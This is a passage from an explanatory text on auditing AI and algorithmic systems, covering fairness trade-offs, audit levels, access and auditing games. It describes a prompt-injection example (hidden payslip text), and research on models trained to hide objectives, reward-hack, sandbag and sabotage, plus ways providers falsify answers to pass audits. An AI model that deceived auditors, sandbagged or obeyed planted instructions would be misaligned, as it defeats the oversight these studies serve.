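Even if a legislature set limits, a system could not always meet every reasonable criterion at once. The best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. *Machine Bias* (2016), by Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, examined its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

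Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores meant nearly the same thing for both groups. Of the Black defendants whom the tool had flagged as medium or high risk, 63% reoffended, compared with 59% of the white defendants it had flagged. Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why the two findings can go together, using an identity that holds within any group:

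FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool flags, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags a non-reoffender.

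Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and that PPV and TPR are both 0.6 in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 (p = 50%) | 200 (p = 20%) |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 80 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in the two groups, but a person who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to be flagged in group A. The same pattern occurred in Broward County, where the base rates were closer, at about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

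*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for numerical scores. It considered three conditions: a score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of reoffending in every group, the average score of people who reoffend should be the same in every group, and so should the average score of people who don't. All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly.

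An auditor who insists on equal false-positive rates has to give up something else, such as equal PPV. If the false-positive rate were 40% in both groups and TPR stayed at 0.6, the tool would flag 320 non-reoffenders in group B along with 120 reoffenders. Only 27% of its flags there would be correct, so a judge would have to read the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group. A judge deciding what a flag means cares about PPV, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend cares about the false-positive rate. An auditor who publishes one verdict has chosen between these measures, even if the auditor doesn't say so in the report.

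The conflict shrinks as the base rates converge. If they were 50% and 45% in the example, the false-positive rates would be 40% and 33%. An auditor might accept these as close enough, but somebody again has to set that limit. The developer could use a different cut-off score for each group, but that means treating people with the same score differently, which may be illegal. New York City's law on hiring software uses another measure, based on how often a tool selects people from each group.

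### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

The figures for COMPAS also depend on what counts as reoffending. ProPublica counted new arrests, but the police don't catch everyone who commits a crime. If they arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour, that group's measured base rate is too high and every figure derived from it is wrong. Social scientists would call this a problem of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The medical program had the same problem, because it predicted cost and its users treated that prediction as a measure of need.

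Tests of general-purpose models are especially prone to measuring something other than what their names suggest, because the names are so broad. A set of school mathematics problems labelled "reasoning" also tests reading, and a model may have seen the answers during training. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with scoring rules) from leading research conferences. They found recurring problems in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose the tasks and scored the answers, and concluded that these problems undermine claims based on the results. The review covered published research benchmarks, so it doesn't show that an auditor's own tests are equally weak, but auditors often borrow from that literature.

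*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general abilities. On several of the benchmarks, the scores mostly rose with ability. A developer could therefore report progress on "safety" just by training a more capable model. That progress might be real, since a model that knows more may give fewer false answers, but a buyer would probably assume the developer had worked on safety.

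Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy from the social sciences in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They separate the broad concept, its precise definition for a particular study, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting measurements. An auditor testing the hiring tool for "customer-service ability" would first define it, perhaps as resolving complaints politely and without a manager's help. The auditor could then check whether the tool's high scorers resolve more complaints that way. If they only write more fluent applications, the tool is measuring writing. Stating the definition separately also lets people dispute it without disputing the arithmetic.

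### Audits against written criteria

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) aim to make auditing algorithms against criteria as orderly as financial auditing. They define a "criterion audit" as an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a normative framework, such as a law. They require the criteria to be public, standardised, and specific enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on each. Auditors must have standardised training and accreditation, and at least some of the results must be published. The team includes staff of BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits, so they know the practical difficulties and have a commercial interest in the method.

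The auditor first learns how the system works and what the law requires of it. In the version Lam and colleagues recommend, the company then submits evidence that the system meets each criterion. The auditor reviews the evidence and checks that it is genuine, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. The published report states whether the system met each criterion, and the system passes only if it met them all.

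Lam and colleagues wrote 14 main criteria for audits under New York City's law on hiring software. Eight concern the statistical analysis of bias, three concern who in the company is responsible for it, and three concern the company's own risk assessment. The law explicitly requires only the statistical analysis. Lam and colleagues added the rest because they think an auditor cannot judge the statistics without knowing how the company made its choices. For example, a tool might show recruiters a ranked list over several pages, and they might mostly contact people on the first page. The company's risk assessment should reveal this, and the auditor can then ask whether the statistics take it into account.

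Lam and colleagues' method makes the auditor's work easier to inspect, but the auditor still has to use judgement. One criterion requires an "appropriate" evaluation of relevant risks, and reasonable auditors could disagree about what is appropriate. The criteria, as worded, also require the company to disclose differences between groups but don't limit how large those differences can be. A tool with a large difference could apparently pass if the company had measured it properly and put someone in charge of the problem. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how to define fairness in numbers, and that companies may shape the standards to suit themselves.

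ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which it governs its AI. The organisation must assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside body can certify that it meets the requirements. The AI developer Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

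The case for a process standard is that a developer may replace its model several times a year, while its procedures for testing and approving models last longer. Good procedures should also catch some problems that the auditor never thought to test for. But under ISO/IEC 42001 each organisation sets its own risk criteria, so two companies could both be certified even if one tolerates far more risk than the other. A certificate is therefore stronger evidence that a company manages its AI systematically than that any particular model is trustworthy.

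The public may also struggle to find out what a certificate required. NTIA calculated that buying the AI assurance standards its commenters had cited from ISO and the engineers' association IEEE would cost more than $1,700. At least one draft was closed to anyone outside the ISO system. Neither fits well with Lam and colleagues' demand for public criteria, and closing a draft limits who can object to a standard before it becomes final.

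### Whether to audit before standards exist

NTIA's commenters were divided over whether independent audits were possible before people had agreed on criteria, and whether government should require them. The accounting firm PwC told the agency that without generally accepted standards, the word "audit" does not convey how much work the auditor did, what it covered, how much assurance it gives or how qualified the auditor was. BSA, the software trade group, expected quality to vary widely because auditors would use different benchmarks. Goodman also cites HRPA, a human-resources group, which opposed requiring outside audits of employment tools for now, partly because they might deepen mistrust. The US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars".

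The fairness conflict strengthens the case for waiting. One auditor could pass COMPAS because its flags are about equally reliable for both groups, and another could fail it because its false-positive rates differ. Without an agreed criterion, a developer can hire the first auditor, and the public cannot tell whether it did. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, went further in a statement published as ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024). She argued that companies should spend their money on developers and engineers rather than auditors and lawyers, and that voluntary frameworks adapt better to a changing technology. However, NIST's voluntary framework lacks the limits an auditor would need.

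On the other side, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a labour organisation, told NTIA that companies' assessments of themselves do too little to protect workers and consumers. The research group GovAI wanted government to require outside audits of the developers of foundation models (large models that others build on), both before and after release. Another commenter, the Certification Working Group, considered the cost of such audits modest compared with the cost of developing the systems.

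The best argument for auditing AI systems before standards exist is that standards take a long time to write. NTIA notes that an ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Hiring tools will reject many applicants in that time, and without audits those applicants would have only the developer's word. Auditing can also begin before there are standards and help to produce them. British companies had auditors in the nineteenth century, but the British accounting profession did not begin issuing formal accounting standards until the 1970s. The comparison is imperfect, because those auditors could start from company law and established bookkeeping.

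NTIA sided mostly with those who wanted to start, and asked that audits incorporate whatever applicable standards federal agencies recognise.

PwC's objection is strongest against audits that pass or fail a system. An auditor can already report the hiring tool's error rates for each group and publish the formulas without giving an overall pass, and readers could then apply their own limits. Waiting for limits to be set makes more sense when a pass is compulsory and failure is penalized, since a company cannot aim for a limit that nobody has set. A law could require measurement and publication first and add limits later. The risk is that lawmakers never add the limits and companies go on advertising the measurements as if they were passes.

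## The kinds of audit and what each can show

An auditor who reads a company's files will find different faults from one who tests its product, even if both apply the same criteria. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) sorts audits by what the auditor examines. A governance audit examines the organisation that develops a model, a model audit examines the model before release, and an application audit examines a product that uses the model. Mökander and colleagues designed the scheme for large language models, which one company usually trains and many others adapt, but it also works for simpler software.

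Suppose a developer trains a language model and a bank uses it in a program that reads each loan application and recommends approving it, refusing it or passing it to a member of staff. Each level of audit could catch a fault here that the other two would probably miss.

### Auditing the organisation

A governance auditor mostly collects documents and interviews staff. At the loan model's developer, the documents would include the model release policy, records of where the training data came from, and minutes of the meeting that approved the release. Mökander and colleagues want the auditor to judge whether the company's procedures follow good practice and could catch the risks specific to language models. The auditor also compiles a dated record of the model's intended purpose, training and testing, and identifies who is responsible for each part, so that someone is accountable for any failure.

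The full report goes to the company's directors and usually stays private. Mökander and colleagues suggest giving extracts to regulators and to companies that build on the model, such as the bank. The auditor can recommend changes, but the directors decide whether to make them.

Suppose the developer has promised to warn customers before it updates the model, but has never given anyone the job. A governance auditor could discover this by asking who sends the warnings. Testing the current model or examining the bank's loans wouldn't reveal it, because the developer hasn't updated anything yet. After the next update, the model could start refusing different applicants without anyone at the bank knowing why.

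A governance audit that finds no faults shows at most that the company had sound procedures and followed them during the audit period. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it is weaker evidence about any particular model. Mökander and colleagues expect governance audits to help directly against deliberate misuse and leaks of personal data, but only indirectly against discrimination and misinformation.

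### Auditing the model

Mökander and colleagues place the model audit after the initial training and before anyone adapts the model to a particular job, so the auditor doesn't know what the model will be used for. The auditor can examine things that don't depend on the use, such as gaps in the training data. The auditor can also test the model on many possible uses and combine the results, but must then decide how much weight to give loan applications, say, relative to translation.

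They recommend testing at least four characteristics. Performance is how well the model does on a range of tasks. Robustness is how well it handles unusual or hostile inputs. Information security is how hard it is to extract the training data, which an auditor can test by checking whether the model has memorised rare sequences such as a customer's account number. For truthfulness, they give the example of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 subject areas. They warn that a good score on it doesn't mean a model will be truthful in a specialised field, so the bank would learn little from it about how accurately the model answers questions about lending law.

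The developer uses the auditor's report to learn what to fix before release, and companies like the bank use it to learn what the model does badly.

Suppose the loan model follows instructions hidden in the documents it reads. An applicant could add white text to a payslip telling the model to ignore existing debts. A model auditor who tested the model with doctored documents would find the fault. A governance auditor might see only that the developer had run every test its policy required. Someone reviewing the bank's past loans would not find it if no applicant had tried the trick.

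Passing a model audit shows that one version of the model reached certain scores on certain tests. If a bank then trains the model further on its own loan records, the scores may no longer hold. Mökander and colleagues doubt that a model auditor can say much about unjust discrimination, because what counts as unjust depends on context and country.

### Auditing the application

Application audits have two parts. In a functionality audit, the auditor checks whether the product's purpose is legal and ethical, and whether it fits the uses the developer intended for the model. If the developer's licence forbids credit decisions, the bank's loan program fails this audit, however accurate it is. In an impact audit, the auditor examines how the product affects people, regardless of its purpose. For the loan program, the auditor would collect applications, recommendations and final decisions, compare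 the results for different groups, and talk to staff and applicants.

Before launch, the auditor can only test the program in a trial environment or reason about its likely effects. After launch, the auditor can also examine records of its actual use. Mökander and colleagues want auditors to audit at both stages, because real conditions differ from trials in ways nobody predicts. They also want at least a summary of the results made public.

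Suppose the program correctly passes applicants with short credit histories, many of them recent immigrants, to the bank's staff because it has too little information to judge them. The staff are busy and refuse nearly all of them without reviewing their applications. The model has worked as designed and the developer's procedures are sound, so neither a model audit nor a governance audit of the developer would reveal the problem. An impact auditor who follows applications through to the final decision would find it.

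At best, the audit shows that this product, as this bank used it, met the stated rules and had acceptable measured effects over a certain period. Another bank with more diligent staff could get a very different result from the same program. Diakopoulos adds that some effects on society only become visible after a long time, which makes them hard to audit.

### Using the levels together

Mökander and colleagues argue that all three levels of audit are necessary and that the results of each should inform the others. The bank's auditor should know about the weaknesses the model auditor found, and the developer should hear what happened to the bank's applicants. A governance auditor can check that the developer has a way to receive such reports. Standards for language models were still emerging when Mökander and colleagues wrote, so they also argue that checking compliance is unlikely to be enough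 and that auditors must look for risks no rule covers.

Although people get hurt by applications, Mökander and colleagues argue that auditors shouldn't examine only those, because the developer is better placed to manage some risks, such as those from the training data. They would require governance and model audits for every developer of language models and use application audits more selectively. This is practical because there are far more applications than developers. But only an application audit would help a refused immigrant in the loan example, so a selective scheme would have to include lending.

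The scheme also suits some frontier developers poorly, because they use new models inside the company before there is a product to audit. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, keep the governance and model levels but add a "system" level between them. This level covers the controls around a model, such as who can access it, what the logs record and how staff respond to incidents. A system audit might reveal that a model is easy to steal even if it passes every test of its behaviour.

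Gomez and colleagues also rate how quickly each kind of audit goes out of date. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards and developers keep changing the models. Governance audits are cheaper and last longer. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the release schedule supports them. Gomez and colleagues cite a major release about every 110 days, so an auditor who tested one model a year would miss at least two others. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise proposes auditing the whole organisation, with defined levels of assurance.

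### Test suites and red-teaming

Auditors can use several methods at more than one level. A scripted test suite is a fixed list of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. For the loan program, it might contain 2,000 invented applications and the correct decision for each. Anyone can run the same list again, so the suite is good for checking whether an update has made the program worse. However, it measures only how the program performs on that list, which can have the same flaws as the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed.

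Red-teamers change their approach as they learn what works, so they can find faults that no scripted test covers. The bank learns more from a successful attack than from a failed one. If a red-teamer gets the program to approve a loan to an invented company, the bank knows that it has a problem. If five people try for two weeks and fail, the bank still doesn't know whether other people, or the same five with more time, would succeed. A useful report therefore states who the red-teamers were, what tools they had and how long they spent.

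### Audits by outsiders and users

Some auditors test a system without asking the company that runs it. Their method comes from social scientists, who have long used it to detect discrimination. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004), for example, sent American employers fictitious CVs that were similar except for the names. CVs with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names. Because the researchers had chosen the names themselves, they could detect discrimination without knowing how employers made their decisions.

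*Auditing Algorithms* (2014), by Christian Sandvig and colleagues, adapted this approach to online platforms. Mökander and colleagues credit the article with starting research on AI auditing. Paired testers could ask for a loan quote with the same income and debts but different names. Researchers can also write software that poses as many users, known as sock puppets, or use a scraper to collect a website's results automatically. Diakopoulos considers data donated by real users more realistic than data from simulated ones. Outside auditors may breach a website's terms of use, and in the United States they have worried about computer crime law.

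If matched applicants get different quotes, the outsider has good evidence of unequal treatment, though not of its cause. Identical quotes rule out unequal treatment only for the differences that the test covered. Mökander and colleagues accordingly distinguish adversarial audits, which aim to expose harm, from collaborative ones, which aim to provide assurance. One advantage of adversarial audits is that a company can't prepare for a test it doesn't know about.

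Ordinary users sometimes audit a system by comparing notes. In 2019, some married couples who shared their finances reported that the Apple Card had offered the husband a much higher credit limit than the wife. Others posted similar stories, and New York's financial regulator investigated. In 2021, the regulator reported that it had analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination. The users had raised a reasonable question, but they couldn't tell from the posts what explained the pattern or how common it was, since people with a complaint are more likely to post.

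*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) examines how users work together on audits, and researchers have since tried to organise this work. *WeAudit* (2025) brings users and AI practitioners together to audit generative AI, and *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) extends crowd auditing to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Users are most valuable for noticing problems that professional auditors wouldn't think to test for. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system is fair, especially for something like a loan program, where applicants rarely see one another's results.

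### Certificates and monitoring

Mökander and colleagues stress that an audit differs from a certification, which also needs standards fixed in advance and institutions that protect the integrity of the process. In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint service that combines two kinds of check. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

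One half is SOC 2, an established examination in which licensed accountants assess an organisation's controls over its information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). At the bank, an examiner might check who can open customers' files. The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until January 15, 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

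The other half, AIUC-1, is a standard for AI agents. Schellman, an assessment firm that gathers audit evidence for it, lists the standard's six principles as security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors and announced its own certificate in May, reported that the process involves thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents, and new tests at least every quarter.

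The combination covers more than either half alone, since a company can guard its files well and still run an agent that is easy to trick. Quarterly tests suit a product that changes often, but if the maker alters the agent the day after a test, the new version could run for almost three months before the next one. Neither half would probably show that the bank's staff were refusing immigrants' applications without reading them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the same warning about narrow audits as NTIA did, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of work.

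Monitoring after release covers some of the time between tests. Mökander and colleagues say most AI audits are snapshots and argue that language models need continuous checks as well. An automated monitor might alert the bank whenever the approval rate for some group leaves a set range. The monitor uses data from real applicants, but the bank will already have refused some of them by the time it gets an alert. The bank's repayment records, like the supermarket's hiring records, cover only the people who were accepted.

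### Gender Shades, an audit that changed products

The best-known case of an outside audit followed by repairs began in 2017. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that labelled faces as male or female. Because existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, they collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified the members' skin on a six-point scale.

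The products were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall, but darker-skinned women, who were 21% of the sample, accounted for at least 61% of each product's errors. Some of the African photographs varied more in pose and lighting, so bad pictures could have caused this disparity. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed the South African photographs alone, which were of consistent quality, and found much the same pattern.

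Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the original audit's test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error, lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Gap in 2017 (points) | Gap in 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
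| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5 |

All three audited companies had released new versions within seven months, and the largest improvements were for darker-skinned women. The other two companies, Amazon and Kairos, still had gaps like those the audited companies had a year earlier. The audit very probably contributed to the repairs, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The comparison doesn't prove this, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and the companies were not assigned to the two groups at random. The auditors gave the three companies their results privately several weeks before publication, then named them all at once. Because the three were competitors, each had a reason not to be the last to improve.

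The follow-up also showed how much an error rate can depend on which answers are counted. Raji and Buolamwini found an error rate of 17% for darker-skinned women when they tested IBM's software. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported about 3.5%, but it counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident.

A company can fix the fault that auditors measured and still leave others in place. In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities (*Saving Face*, 2020). In identifying gender, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was now 0.5 points or less for Microsoft and Amazon, which earlier auditors had publicly tested, and 19 points for Clarifai, which they had not. But in guessing age, Microsoft and Amazon each had a gap of about 29 points. The sample was small, and nobody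 had measured the age gaps before the earlier audits, but the results suggest that companies fix the tasks on which auditors publicly report failures.

Raji and colleagues therefore objected to bills that would have made such audits a condition for approving facial analysis products. They also questioned whether software should sort people by gender at all, since even an accurate version excludes some transgender and non-binary people. In Mökander and colleagues' terms, that question belongs to a functionality audit, whereas Gender Shades measured performance. Other auditors found similar faults in other systems. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, describes an audit of five commercial image-tagging systems that also performed worse on people with dark skin.

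### The most that a clean result permits

| Kind | Object | Evidence | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | The developer | Documents, records, interviews | It had sound procedures and followed them |
| Model audit | One version of a model | Training data and test results | This version reached these scores on these tests |
| Application audit | A product in use | Its purpose, decisions and effects | It met the stated rules, with acceptable measured effects, in this setting and period |
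| Test suite | A model or product | Scored answers to a fixed list | It scored this well on the list |
| Red-teaming | A model, product or its defences | Attempted attacks | These attackers failed with this much time and these tools |
| Outsider audit without permission | A public product | Matched testers, simulated users, scraped results | The test found no difference in the cases tried |
| User audit | A product in use | Users' reports | These users reported no problem |
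| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | A company's controls and its AI agent | Control records and repeated adversarial tests | Both met the criteria when last examined |
| Monitoring | A product in use | Logs and alerts | The measured results have stayed within the set limits so far |

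## What the auditor is allowed to see

The second premise of the argument for earned trust is that an auditor can obtain the evidence relevant to the criteria. With commercial AI systems, the company being audited usually decides how much evidence to hand over. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) found that, as far as was publicly known, all outside audits of the leading models had relied on black-box access, which meant the auditors could do little more than send inputs to a system and see its outputs.

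### Degrees of access

With black-box access to the bank's loan program, an auditor can submit invented applications and read the recommendations. This can reveal an indefensible refusal but can't prove that the program will never make one, because nobody can try every possible application. The auditor also can't study the program's parts separately. If the bank has put a filter around the model to block improper replies, the auditor sees only what gets through and learns little about what would happen if the filter failed.

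An auditor with white-box access can inspect and run the model's internal workings, including its weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its outputs. The auditor can then calculate which small changes to an input would push the model toward a bad answer, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, came from making these calculations on models with public weights and then trying the results on the secret ones.

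An auditor with white-box access can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a small number of new examples can undo much of that training. Fine-tuning therefore gives the auditor an idea of what the model could do for someone who stole it.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, offers another kind of evidence. To test whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics, an auditor with black-box access can only compare its answers to conservatives and liberals on as many questions as time allows. White-box access lets the auditor check whether the model's internal activity differs at all between the two groups. If no analysis of that activity could tell the groups apart, the auditor would have much stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander. Casper and colleagues concede that the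 methods for this are still imperfect.

Outside-the-box access means access to documents, training data, internal test results and staff. Governance audits rely mainly on it, but it also helps people who test models, because they can see which tests the developer ran and concentrate on the ones it didn't. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. This access is less useful when records are poor. An auditor who is allowed to read everything may find that nobody recorded where the training data came from. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers often regard documentation as optional and too time-consuming, and that poor records and logs are a major obstacle to audits.

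| Access | What the auditor can do with the loan program | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit applications and read the recommendations | That certain failures exist, and how common they are among the cases tried |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible answer | How close the model came to answering differently |
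| White-box | Examine, attack and retrain the model itself | Failures and hidden abilities that ordinary questions rarely reveal |
| Outside-the-box | Read training records and internal test results, and question staff | How a fault arose, and whether the developer knew about it |

### When outputs are enough

The outputs are the best evidence for some questions. If a regulator wants to know whether the loan program approves men and women with the same finances equally often, the auditor has to count approvals, and reading the weights wouldn't change the count. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only black-box access to find the faults that three companies then repaired.

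*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system. The method works for any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over the AI Act. It said there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave testing of inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and worry that if black-box audits become the norm, regulators will struggle to ask for more later.

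Casper and colleagues also warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased. This matters to a bank that is about to offer loans in a new region, where the same reasoning could produce different results, though it may not matter to a regulator enforcing a law about last year's approval rates.

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. A bank's claim that its program approved men and women at similar rates last quarter is about outputs, though the auditor still needs the bank's real applications to check it. The claim that a model can't help anyone carry out a cyberattack covers every possible input, as well as what the model could do after someone tampered with it. Black-box tests can refute that second claim but can't do much to confirm it.

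### Looking for a flaw that somebody planted

Researchers can measure how well auditors do by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In the best-known of these auditing games, Marks and colleagues (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025) trained a model to exploit faults in how its training rewarded it, then trained it to hide this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and four teams, and people who know the answer can't play the same game again.

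AI agents can attempt the same auditing game repeatedly, because each new copy knows nothing about earlier attempts. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that an agent with chat, interpretability tools and training-data search solved the game 13% of the time. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning, which supports Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access. But the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so the figures may overstate its ability.

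Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They planted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country's interests and hostility to AI regulation, in a total of 56 models, and trained the models not to confess. An agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second model wrote a variety of texts for the target model to continue.

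That tool and the next two best were all black-box tools. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than three points on those trained most thoroughly not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, often failed to use good tools or got distracted by misleading results. They conclude that how a tool is set up for the agent matters as much as the tool itself, though this may change with more capable agents, and Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available. The result is evidence that deeper access doesn't automatically make an audit better. But the best tools needed more control over the model's input than ordinary users have, so it doesn't show that a public chat window is enough.

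These success rates also limit how much assurance a clean report can give. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and an auditor finds 58% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. A clean report then lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 4.5%. That estimate is optimistic, because the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder task for auditors at the UK AI Security Institute. They had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during tests. Two were, and the other three were honest but had odd habits. The auditors could examine the models' internal workings, but after 160 person-hours they had classified only one model correctly. They had accused all three honest models of sandbagging and missed one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80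 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would average.

However, training brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which made it hard for the auditors to tell the two kinds apart. An auditor may therefore be able to find out how dangerous a model could be without learning whether it was hiding anything.

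The best results came from a game in which the models made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. An Anthropic researcher working with an auditing agent identified all five within two hours. Working alone, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations but lost it when summarising thousands of them. Anthropic's audit can apparently catch an overt saboteur, as long as a person reads some of the conversations.

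### When the auditor gets special answers

In those games, the auditors at least knew that they had the right model. A dishonest company can make its product behave well only when it is being audited. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of doing this with diesel cars. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory results were accurate, but they couldn't be used to judge emissions on the road. Automotive Fleet reported that regulators found the software after an independent emissions analysis by West Virginia University researchers, working with a non-profit organisation, raised doubts.

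*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes the results of black-box audits as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. This holds only if the auditor and the customers are using the same system under the same conditions. Companies often know which questions come from an auditor, because regulators usually announce their audits. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Reuters found that Meta had tracked what Japanese regulators searched for when they were investigating scam advertisements, and had deleted the advertisements those searches would find. The regulators saw a cleaner library, but Meta had avoided the cost of checking its advertisers systematically. (A model may also recognise a test without any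 help from its maker, but that is a separate problem.)

Godinot and colleagues show how few answers a company would need to falsify to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor submits 400 loan applications, half from men and half from women, and the rules allow the approval rates to differ by at most ten percentage points. The true difference is eleven. Each answer the company changes moves one group's rate by half a point, so two false answers out of 400 turn a fail into a pass. In general, a company has to change at least (d − ε) × n answers, where d is the true difference, ε is the limit and n is the size of the smaller group. A larger test therefore makes cheating harder, unless it includes few people from one group.

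An auditor can fight back by including some applications to which the program's normal answers are already known, perhaps because someone submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the company can't recognise these checks, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

where N is the number of applications, m the number of false answers and k the number of checks. With 400 applications and 20 checks, the auditor has only about a 10% chance of noticing two false answers, but an 88% chance of noticing 40.

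Godinot and colleagues' remedy is to require the company to answer many more questions than the auditor will use. A cryptographic technique lets the auditor retrieve the answers it needs without revealing which ones they are. Because the company doesn't know which answers count, it has to falsify many more to be confident of passing, which makes it easier to catch. The method adds little computation, but it needs a regulator with the power to impose it.

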